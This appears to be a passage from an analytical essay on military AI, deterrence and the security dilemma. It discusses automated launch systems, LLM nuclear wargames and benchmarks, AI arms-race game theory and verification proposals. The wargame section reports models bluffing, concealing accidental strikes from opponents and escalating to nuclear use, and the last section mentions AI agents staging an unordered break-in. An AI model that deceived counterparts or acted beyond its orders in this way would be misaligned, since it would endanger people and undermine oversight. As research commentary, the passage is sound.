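|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Higher; 20% strongly opposed intervening, against 10.9% without automation |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, 2024 | Higher with automation | No statistically significant difference |
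| 117 British members of parliament, 2024 | About 39% in both versions | Support for intervening about 9 points lower with automation |

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call these effects "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an essay on the results. In the first sample, 42% to 47% of people still supported intervening, depending on the version they read.

The results for the members of parliament don't fit the theory well. If automation works by making a threat more credible, the members should have found the automated threat more credible, but they didn't. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. The second explanation has much more to do with facing voters than with reading an opponent's intentions.

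In the first sample, automation also added just over 13 points to people's estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO stayed out. Both chances of war in the formula above therefore rose by about the same amount, so obeying Putin reduced the risk by no more than it had before. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident might still push people to give in. It might, but logically that fear is a reason to get the system switched off, which staying out of Estonia would not achieve.

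A learned system would make this problem worse than a simple one would. The threat is effective only if the machine fires when the enemy crosses the line and at no other time. A few written rules can at least describe that line clearly, but nobody can say exactly which radar picture would set off a neural network. The most credible automated threat may therefore come from a system with hardly any AI.

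Outside an experiment, no researcher can assure the other side that the system is on. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state would not share the code, for fear of revealing a weakness, and that it could bluff to get the benefit without the danger. A commitment made in software is also weak, because the programmer who removed a leader's power to call off a launch can secretly restore it. Schwartz and Horowitz answer that a rival doesn't need to be certain, because even a modest chance that the claim is true might worry it. That is reasonable, but an ordinary nuclear threat can also worry a rival who isn't certain it would be carried out.

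### Three models in a nuclear crisis

An automated launch system carries out a decision that people made earlier, but a language model can help make the decision, so it matters how the model reacts to threats. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games. Each pair met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total, and the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

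The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then separately chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack on cities.

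Because the models announced their intentions separately from their actions, Payne could measure how often they bluffed. When little was at stake, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, which earned it a reputation for honesty. Once it moved into the middle of the range, where nuclear threats begin, in 70% of cases it went further than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time across the tournament. It described its unpredictability as a tool, much as Richard Nixon did when he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he was mad.

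| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

(The wins leave out the games that models played against themselves.)

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when there was a deadline. In open-ended games it signalled restraint and acted accordingly, and its opponents learned that they could safely pressure it. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

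GPT-5.2's opponents were slow to notice the change. In another game, GPT-5.2 had been announcing stronger actions than it took, and Gemini concluded that the nuclear warnings were a bluff. Gemini predicted a large conventional attack on the turn when GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes. Schelling would have recognised this failure. A reputation is based on how someone behaved in earlier circumstances, and Gemini's evidence came from turns when GPT-5.2 still had time to recover.

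Threats rarely worked. The opponent stepped down after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which includes threats and alerts. This may be a serious failure of deterrence, but judging that requires comparing it with the rate at which opponents stepped down after ordinary moves. Credible threats did not prevent escalation either. When Claude played itself, each side believed the other's threats, yet the game reached nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh.

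### What the rules rewarded

These results reflect the rules as well as the models. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. The models didn't see the scores behind the actions, but they could see territory change hands. A large enough nuclear strike could win before the victim could retaliate, and mutual destruction counted only if both players chose all-out war in the same turn. Second-strike capability therefore mattered much less in the game than it would in a real crisis.

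The rules also help to explain Payne's most alarming finding, that no model ever made a concession. The models had eight ways to give ground, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but the mildest action they took was to return their forces to where they had started, which they did 45 times. Payne suggests that training may have taught them to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. But the instructions also discouraged concessions. In one scenario the models were warned that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that defeat would end the regime. Territory was the only measure of success, so they had little to gain by conceding.

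Some instructions came close to ordering a nuclear attack. Those for a scenario about fear of a first strike stated that success required "decisive nuclear action". This scenario was one of the four with deadlines, so, as Payne acknowledges, the deadline was not the only difference between games with and without one. The contest over minerals contained no such hint, which suggests that the deadline had an effect of its own.

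Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with a more extreme one, to represent a technical failure or a disobedient officer. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and limited nuclear strikes in the other, and the program turned both into attacks on cities. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, takes its title from this result. The two accidental wars should not be ignored, because GPT-5.2 had escalated far enough for an accident to cause all-out war. The program's rule is a version of what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. A player who makes ten nuclear moves, each with a 10% risk, has a 65% chance of at least one accident.

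The models handled accidents badly. The program told a model when its own move had been an accident, and the model could have told its opponent. Accidents happened on 46 turns, and no model explicitly disclosed one. Some planned to benefit from looking reckless. Their opponents saw only the action and treated it as deliberate. The two governments with patrol boats at the reef would face the same problem, but they could at least telephone each other and offer to hand over the logs.

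The best-known numbers are also in some doubt. Payne counts a model as having reached tactical nuclear use if it chose that action or anything above it on his scale. But two of the higher actions are only threats to destroy cities, and Claude once preferred such a threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". The percentages may therefore include games in which a model used no nuclear weapons. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, while King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the same figure to threats. His paper gives 95% for both, so a reader who sees only the headline can't tell which is meant.

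### The same question five times

A much larger test produced far fewer nuclear strikes. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, uses 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Half concern crises, and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences to some versions. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

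In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike. The share of nuclear answers ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended a nuclear strike in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so the difference can't be entirely due to the choice of models. Part of it arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A model that chose a nuclear strike on 5% of its turns would do so at least once in 64% of 20-turn games. Each side in a game also responds to a series of provocations, while each benchmark question covers only one decision.

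The models' answers depended a good deal on which country they were advising. On average they gave nuclear answers 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because Pakistan does threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a war. In a small sample of answers they examined closely, a quarter of those for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike had smaller effects, raising the share of nuclear answers by at most eight percentage points. For most models the change was not statistically significant.

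The least reassuring result is how inconsistent the models were. All five answers to a crisis prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The 43% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because a model that gives its most common answer 85% of the time will give it five times in a row only 44% of the time. The switching between nuclear and non-nuclear options is more worrying, because an officer who asks once can't tell that asking again might have produced a nuclear threat.

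Consistent answers don't necessarily reflect good judgement. Gemini gave the same answer all five times on 72% of crisis prompts, more than any other model, and it also recommended nuclear strikes most often.

### Earlier games and simple remedies

Researchers had seen similar behaviour in older models. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and occasionally to nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in the escalation. A policy brief on that work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI mentions a 2021 study in which wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the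 United States and China, and found the models more aggressive in some respects.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's experiment to see whether an ordinary user could make a model escalate less. They used a small model from the French company Mistral that had little safety training. Lowering its "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word, from 1 to almost zero cut the average escalation score by 48%. Separately, prompting the model to write some thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%.

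Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a model's aggressiveness is not fixed, but they ran each version only ten times. The ten games with the original settings produced about six nuclear actions in total, so the fall to zero under the de-escalation prompt could partly be luck. Their game also didn't measure whether a country achieved its aims, and a country can always avoid escalation by giving up everything it has. A military could easily add a de-escalation prompt, but it could just as easily leave it out or tell the model to be bold instead.

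In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, accidentally showed how much such instructions matter. They let AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began after the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

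League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the goals in a game rather than from the model. They admit that a few runs of each version can't prove this, and that the free-form moves in their games may also have mattered. Payne's results suggest that the model matters too. In his alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns under the same rules without going beyond nuclear signalling. League and Dawson propose a fairly inexpensive test in which one model plays a few hundred games and only the goals and the format of the moves change.

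A more general weakness of all these studies is that no one dies if a model launches, and the model may well recognise that it is in a game. Human players also know they are in a game, so the best comparison would be with people playing under the same rules, which neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues have. The political scientist Reid Pauly found in records of Cold War wargames that the American officials who played them were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The models look reckless by comparison, but the comparison is imperfect because those officials weren't playing for points of territory.

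A fixed list of actions can also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of crisis prompts, models chose it 19% of the time, usually to combine options or attach conditions to them, as diplomats constantly do. Finally, both studies describe particular versions of models, which companies replace within months. Payne expected newer models to soon supersede the ones he tested, and perhaps to behave differently.

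### Alien, imitator or faulty instrument

Kissinger and his co-authors feared machines that reach conclusions in ways no human could follow. If language models were like that, a government could not estimate how a rival that relied on them would respond to a threat, and Arland's figures of 90% and 30% would be useless. The government would instead have to depend on missiles that can survive an attack.

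The games give only limited support to this fear. The models wrote about reputation, resolve and windows of opportunity in terms familiar to students of Schelling, but they seemed strangely casual about using nuclear weapons first. Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that held back Kennedy and Khrushchev. But he also notes that their training texts include a large Cold War literature that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, so they may have learned this attitude from human writing.

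Much of the evidence fits imitation better. The advice that models gave China reflected its promise, and Claude justified one escalation by repeating the scenario's warning that the opportunity might not come again. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before. League and Dawson also cite Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie's argument that the texts used to train models contain far more about coercion than about restraint. This is plausible, since strategists write books about threats, and little is written about disputes that governments settle quietly.

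An AI that imitates human strategists would be easier to deter than one that reasons in unfamiliar ways, because it would respond to familiar signals. A rival might even predict its advice by running a copy. If a state knew which commercial model its rival's planners used, it could describe the crisis to the same model and see what it advised. But the rival's prompt, secret data and settings would all be different, and these change the answer. The larger danger is that both sides' AI advisers were trained on the same books and recommend the same next step in escalation. An AI that imitates human strategists may also fail in a crisis unlike any in its training data.

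Inconsistent answers would damage deterrence in a different way, by making signals less informative. Suppose that half the time Borland's government follows a model that has a 50% chance of recommending that it call up the reserves. Borland would then call them up 70% of the time instead of 90% if it is ready to fight, and 40% instead of 30% if it is bluffing. When Arland sees the reserves assemble, it should therefore put the chance that Borland would fight at about 43% instead of 56%. Random escalation also raises the chance of war whether or not the other side gives in, so it gives that side no added reason to yield.

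On present evidence, these models look most like imitators whose answers are inconsistent and depend heavily on how people set up the question. The inconsistency is the easiest part to deal with, because a staff can ask a model the same question fifty times and report how the answers divide, which it cannot do with a general. But a general's character stays the same from year to year, so a rival can study it. GPT-5.2's opponents misjudged it within a single game when a deadline approached. A government that spent years learning how its rival's AI adviser behaves could find that knowledge out of date as soon as the supplier installs a new version.

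## The security dilemma in competition over AI

A government that cannot predict its rival's AI may decide that it is safest to have better AI of its own. The rival then has the same reason to improve, and both can end up poorer and no safer. This is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to become safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Robert Jervis observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that people within a country can put bars on their windows without endangering others, but states have few measures that are so harmless. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies.

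### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis thought the dilemma was severe in some periods and mild in others, depending on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar of the rival's spending on attack, two states that fear each other can both make themselves safe and then stop arming. If it offsets less, both will probably put their money into attack. The other is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state that relies on fortresses, for example, poses little threat to its neighbours because it cannot use them to invade.

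| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **The same weapons serve for both** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to arm and act like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close | The dilemma remains, but states can be fairly safe at the same time. Most of history looks like this |
| **The weapons differ** | No dilemma, but aggression can pay. Peaceful states get some warning | Doubly stable |

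When offensive and defensive weapons differ, peaceful states can recognise each other by what they buy, aggressors reveal themselves before they attack, and governments can agree to ban offensive weapons. AI makes all of this harder. A program that finds flaws in computer code works equally well for repairing one's own network and breaking into someone else's. Because software is so easy to copy, a state that has tested one AI pilot can put it into every suitable aircraft it owns. Jervis assumed that building up offensive weapons takes a fair amount of time, "as it almost always does", but Arland could switch its patrol boats overnight from following intruders to firing at them. An inspector who had examined the boats the day before would not know about the change. Even an inspector on board could struggle to detect it because, as Horowitz points out, nobody can directly observe how autonomous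 a system is.

Hardware is easier to classify as offensive or defensive than the software that controls it. Jervis treated immobility and short range as signs of defence, and both still apply when a weapon uses AI. A gun bolted to a pier in Borland's harbour cannot seize the reef, however capable its software. These signs are not fully reliable, since short-range weapons can also cover an advance, as Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles did when it attacked Israel in 1973. They hardly help at all with cyberattacks, which need no special hardware. AI therefore makes it dangerously harder to tell offence from defence, more so for hacking than for guns, but Jervis always expected technology to affect how easily states can tell the two apart.

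### Does AI favour the attacker?

Governments have often misjudged whether attack or defense has the advantage. Before 1914 they concluded from Bismarck's quick victories that attack did, so each side felt pressed to move first. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave defense the advantage. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, analysts thought that $20,000 missiles had made half-million-dollar tanks a bad investment, but they later reconsidered.

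In land warfare, AI seems to help whoever can see the other side's forces. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, cites reports that an American operator can approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. A former legal adviser to the Israeli military said AI does in a week what once took about 20 officers 250 days. That speed is as useful to a defender watching an armoured column cross open fields as it is to an attacker with a long list of buildings to destroy. In Ukraine, cheap drones have made it hard for either army to gather troops for an assault.

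Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe suggested a more general answer in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They asked what happens when both sides invest more, and found in several models that extra investment favours attack while investment is low and defence once it is high. Hacking is a good illustration. Suppose a military network has 20 unknown flaws, and two equally good teams look for them, one to break in and the other to make repairs. Each team finds any particular flaw with probability s, independently of the other. The attackers need one flaw that the defenders missed:

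Chance of a break-in = 1 − (1 − s × (1 − s))²⁰

If both teams are poor and s is 1%, the chance of a break-in is about 18%. If AI raises s to 50% for both, a break-in is almost certain. At 99%, the chance falls back to about 18%, because the defenders have found nearly everything first.

The 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic's Mythos model found in OpenBSD suggests that human searchers had been far from the safe end of this range. To reach that end, defenders must also repair the flaws they find. If they find 99% of flaws but repair only nine in ten of those, the chance of a break-in is about 90%, instead of 18% if they repair them all. Armed forces run much old equipment that they cannot easily take out of service for repairs, so attackers may keep the advantage for some years even if AI eventually favours defence.

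Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, disputes the usual view that states are worse off the more the balance favours attack. When attack is very strong, wars are likely but tend to be quick and small. When attack is moderately strong, states need large forces to deter each other, and the wars that do happen are longer and more destructive. If this is right, AI would do most harm by weakening a strong defence without making attack decisive. Nuclear powers have little reason to be reassured, because a quick victory over one of them could provoke retaliation.

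### A game of restraint

Jervis used a story from Rousseau to explain why states that want peace may still arm. Hunters who work together can trap a stag and eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter who doubts his companions will therefore chase a rabbit himself, even though he prefers venison.

Suppose Arland and Borland must each decide whether to race for more powerful military AI or hold back. Each number is the value of an outcome to Arland, and Borland's position is the same.

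| | Borland holds back | Borland races |
|---|---|---|
| **Arland holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Arland races** | 3 | 2 |

If p is the probability, in Arland's view, that Borland will hold back, then

Value of holding back = 4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

Value of racing = 3p + 2 × (1 − p) = p + 2

Holding back is better only if 4p is greater than p + 2, which means p must exceed two thirds, or about 67%. Although both governments prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, a 60% chance that the other will hold back is not enough to make holding back the better choice.

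Suppose that being left behind is a disaster worth −4 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 4p − 4 × (1 − p), and p has to exceed six sevenths, or about 86%. This increase comes entirely from fear of the worst outcome, since Borland is no more hostile and winning the race is worth no more than before. Borland needs the same 86% confidence in Arland, so a rumour that lowers that confidence to 80% could set off the mutual fear that Schelling described.

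Much therefore depends on how much falling behind would harm a state, which Jervis considered the strongest driver of the dilemma. He quoted Adam Smith's reply to a friend who feared for England: "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation". A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country had such a margin of safety, while supporters said a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. Today's nuclear powers have second-strike forces, which should keep the damage from a lag in AI well short of national destruction unless the leading state's AI could disable those forces.

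Inspection can make up for a lack of trust. Let d be the chance that a state discovers its rival's secret racing in time to catch up, in which case both get 2, as in an open race. With −4 as the cost of being left behind, the required confidence becomes

6 × (1 − d) / (7 − 5d)

| Chance of discovery in time | Value of holding back if the rival races | Value of racing if the rival holds back | Confidence needed |
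|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −4 | 3 | 86% |
| 50% | −1 | 2.5 | 67% |
| 90% | 1.4 | 2.1 | 24% |

Even inspection that works half the time cancels the effect of the more frightening payoff. If it works 90% of the time, Arland can hold back even when it thinks Borland will probably cheat.

The game assumes that both governments prefer mutual restraint to winning. Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests otherwise. If racing alone is worth 5 and mutual restraint is worth 4 to each government, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each government then does better by racing, whatever its rival does, and trust does not help. Inspection still can, because a government that cheats on a restrained rival gets 5 if undiscovered but only 2 if discovered. Once the chance of discovery exceeds one third, cheating is worth less on average than mutual restraint. Verification is therefore most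 valuable between governments that have good reason to distrust each other, although they are also the least likely to let inspectors in.

### Whether "arms race" is the right name

In an arms race, each side arms faster because the other does. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, wrote this as an equation, which Jervis thought fitted the years before 1914 well. For Arland's spending it says

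Growth = k × (Borland's spending) − a × (Arland's own spending) + g

Here k measures how strongly Arland reacts to Borland, a measures how much existing costs restrain its spending, and g stands for motives unrelated to Borland's arms. If a = 1 and g = 10 for both countries, each country's spending settles at 10 when k is 0, at 20 when k is 0.5 and at 100 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, spending never settles.

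High spending on AI doesn't by itself prove that there is an arms race, because g, the spending that would happen without a rival, may be large. American and Chinese companies would build data centres to sell chatbots and write software even if their countries were not military rivals. Whether there is an arms race depends on how much k, each country's reaction to the other's spending, adds to this.

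There is some evidence that the United States and China are reacting to each other. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that both militaries were investing in AI to gain an advantage over the other. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", and cited the strikes on Iran, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) warns that fear of being left behind may push a state to put more AI into its nuclear forces. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes fierce competition or even an arms race, and notes that China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights"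 of science and technology.

However, the word "race" implies that the US and China have the same goal. *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a June 2026 Brookings discussion, starts from the observation that the two countries follow different AI strategies. China's 2025 "AI Plus" plan, for example, set targets for how widely its economy should use AI, which a country can meet without having the most powerful model. "Arms race" seems a fair description of some military programmes, such as drones and targeting software, but a poor one for the whole competition, where commercial motives are so strong.

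The name matters because it can change which options governments consider. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and recommended going ahead. Jervis noticed that it never mentioned the possibility of neither building. Officials who assume a race similarly leave out the possibility that neither side races, which is the 4 in Arland's table, and without it racing is the only sensible choice.

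Officials may also misread a rival's reaction. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally suggested to Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty, and Acheson agreed. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection showed that the Soviet Union was planning aggression. An American official who knows that a new targeting system is meant to defend Taiwan may similarly treat China's alarm as evidence of bad intentions.

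### Stopping the winner by sabotage

Some strategists think a race for the most powerful AI could be stable because the losers would not let anyone win. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI. They wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, Kissinger's co-author, and they mean by superintelligence an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their case depends on five claims:

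1. A state that built superintelligence first could dominate its rivals.
2. The rivals would notice the attempt in time.
3. They could disable the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, by striking its data centres.
4. They would accept the risks of doing so rather than be dominated.
5. Every government knows this, so none will make an all-out attempt.

They present this as a description of the present as well as a proposal, since in their view sabotage is already relatively easy.

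Jason Ross Arnold disputed the second claim in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argued that rivals can watch chips and data centres, but a better algorithm might let a modest project overtake a large one, and progress could come too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that deterrence doesn't need perfect knowledge, and that spies can learn a lot about projects of this size. The claim about spies is plausible for today's leading companies, which employ thousands of people. It would be less plausible if a government moved the work to a secret site, and the threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to do that.

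Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), added that nobody knows where the red line is, since AI improves a little every month and a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that deterrence has often worked with blurred lines, and that governments could draw one at AI that improves itself with hardly any human involvement. That is a sensible line, but a company can approach it gradually by automating one research task after another. In November 2026 the British government warned that this point might be near, though no single step had obviously crossed the line.

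The objection about escalation is more serious. Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, warned in 2025 that attacks on a nuclear power's data centres could lead to war. The defenders of MAIM answer that sabotage can start with covert and limited cyberattacks, and that bombing is a last resort. Some invented numbers show what the attacker would have to believe. Suppose Borland would lose 500 if Arland dominated it and 1,000 in a war, and sabotage carries a 20% chance of war. The expected cost of sabotage is then 200, and if it is certain to stop the project, Borland should act once Arland's chance of success passes

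200 / 500 = 40%

If Arland has backup copies of its model and sabotage would only halve Arland's chance of success, Borland should wait to sabotage it until that chance passes 80%. Borland would then need very good intelligence on Arland's progress, because acting a few weeks later could be too late.

MAIM also creates its own security dilemma. To make the threat credible, Borland has to break into Arland's networks in advance, and Arland can't tell whether the intruders are there to stop a superintelligence or to prepare for an ordinary war. Arland will probably hide and disperse its data centres in response, which makes the project harder to watch. The possibility of sabotage may well make governments more cautious. But MAIM is a much weaker basis for stability than mutual assured destruction, because it requires a state to attack first because of a forecast rather than retaliate after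 an attack it can see.

### What agreements could reveal or restrain

Governments have less dangerous ways to reduce each other's fears. During the Cold War they developed confidence-building measures, which are agreed steps that lower the risk of accidental or mistaken conflict. Following Marie-France Desjardins, Horowitz lists four usual kinds: sharing information, allowing inspectors or observers, setting "rules of the road" for military operations, and limiting how ready forces are to fight. These measures are usually less formal than arms control and do not restrict most of the competition.

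Horowitz's proposal for an autonomous incidents agreement would suit the two patrol boats at the reef. It is modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies shared information and notified each other of certain movements. He thinks that agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". A modern version could require Arland and Borland to announce where they use armed uncrewed boats and forbid those boats to point targeting radar at each other. It would work best in peacetime, because in a crisis neither side could be sure what software the other's boats were running. Speed is another reason to settle such rules early. A commentary in China-US Focus warns that, without good communication, faster exchanges of attack and defence could turn an isolated incident into a confrontation that is hard to contain.

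In September 2026 two experts from a long-running unofficial dialogue published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. AsiaOne reports that Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself, and some protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government had publicly endorsed these ideas when they were published.

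Later that month, however, the White House announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Lonergan. She stresses that these come with no verification or enforcement and would not slow either country's AI development. At a meeting in Shenzhen in November, the two leaders agreed that humans must stay in the loop on major military AI decisions, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side explained how this would work.

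The missing explanation could cause trouble because, as Su and colleagues point out, countries understand "human control" differently. Arland might take it to mean that an officer must approve every shot, and Borland that an officer must be able to stop one. Each could keep the promise as it understood it and still accuse the other of cheating. Jiang has asked for a shared definition for this reason. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons lacks the same explanation, and Breaking Defense urged both leaders to have officials work out how to implement and verify the statement.

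A hotline has a different weakness, because it works only if somebody answers. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls. AsiaOne quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Automated cyberattacks could be over in minutes. The two governments might do better to agree in advance on a few standard messages, such as "we did not order this and are investigating", that a duty officer is allowed to send without seeking approval.

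Incident reports and pledges leave the strongest motive for racing untouched, because they don't show whether a rival is secretly building something much more powerful. For that, inspectors would probably have to look at chips. Yonadav Shavit described one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips in data centres would occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips and test whether the records match the training that the owner has declared. If a secret project uses 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

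1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

In the restraint game, a 95% chance of discovery lowers the confidence Arland needs from 86% to about 13%. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. If there is an even chance that Borland's project runs in a hidden data centre, the chance of discovery halves and the confidence Arland needs rises to about 68%. Large training runs take weeks or months, which gives inspectors time. The method would not detect a new firing rule in a patrol boat, because such a rule needs hardly any computing power.

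Any such measure also gives something to a rival. Horowitz worries that disclosure could make a rival's AI more reliable and so more effective, and he thinks the easiest step would be to share safety technology that does not add to military power. He compares such technology to permissive action links, the electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. Jervis recalled that around 1960 some American analysts even thought both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. The same reasoning would favour helping China to avoid false alarms.

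Britain has proposed a broader agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". Andy Burnham called for it on 30 November 2026 and wants it agreed during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). It has four parts: people must be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in; developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check developers' work; and AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

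| Measure | What it would reveal | What it would restrain |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Where armed machines operate, and perhaps how they react to others | Dangerous behaviour when they meet, but not their number or power |
| Hotline or incident channel | Whether a government says an action was unintended | Nothing directly; it may prevent a hasty response |
| Sisson's and Jiang's red lines | Very little without inspection | Attacks that AI starts by itself on nuclear command systems |
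| Sampling chips | Large training runs in known data centres | Secret attempts to build a much stronger model |
| Manchester Compact | Risks, incidents and the findings of outside experts | Unclear until governments agree on standards |

The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so the compact could in principle bring all three under the same rules. Independent checks would do most to ease the security dilemma, if the American and Chinese governments both trusted the experts and could read their findings. But the compact's four parts mainly concern the companies that develop AI and don't mention armed forces. A company could report every incident in its laboratory while an army secretly used the same model, and the army's rivals would have as much reason to race as before.

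## Whose security is at stake, and AI systems as a source of danger

Theories of the security dilemma mostly assume that states need protection from other states. Baldwin left both points open by asking "for whom?" and "from what threats?" The answer to the first could be a soldier, a country or the whole human species, and the answer to the second could be an earthquake. Military AI makes both questions harder to ignore. It can protect a state while making people less safe, and in July 2026 AI agents carried out a large break-in that no government or criminal had ordered.

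### One targeting system, three verdicts

Suppose Arland and Borland are at war, and Borland fires rockets at Arland's troops from launchers in and around a town. Arland's officers can either spend an hour reviewing each target, by which time many launchers will have moved, or use AI to find and approve targets within a minute. The figures below are invented.

| Deaths in the whole war | One-hour review | One-minute review |
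|---|---|---|
| Arland's soldiers | 100 | 40 |
| Borland's civilians | 20 | 110 |
| Total | 120 | 150 |

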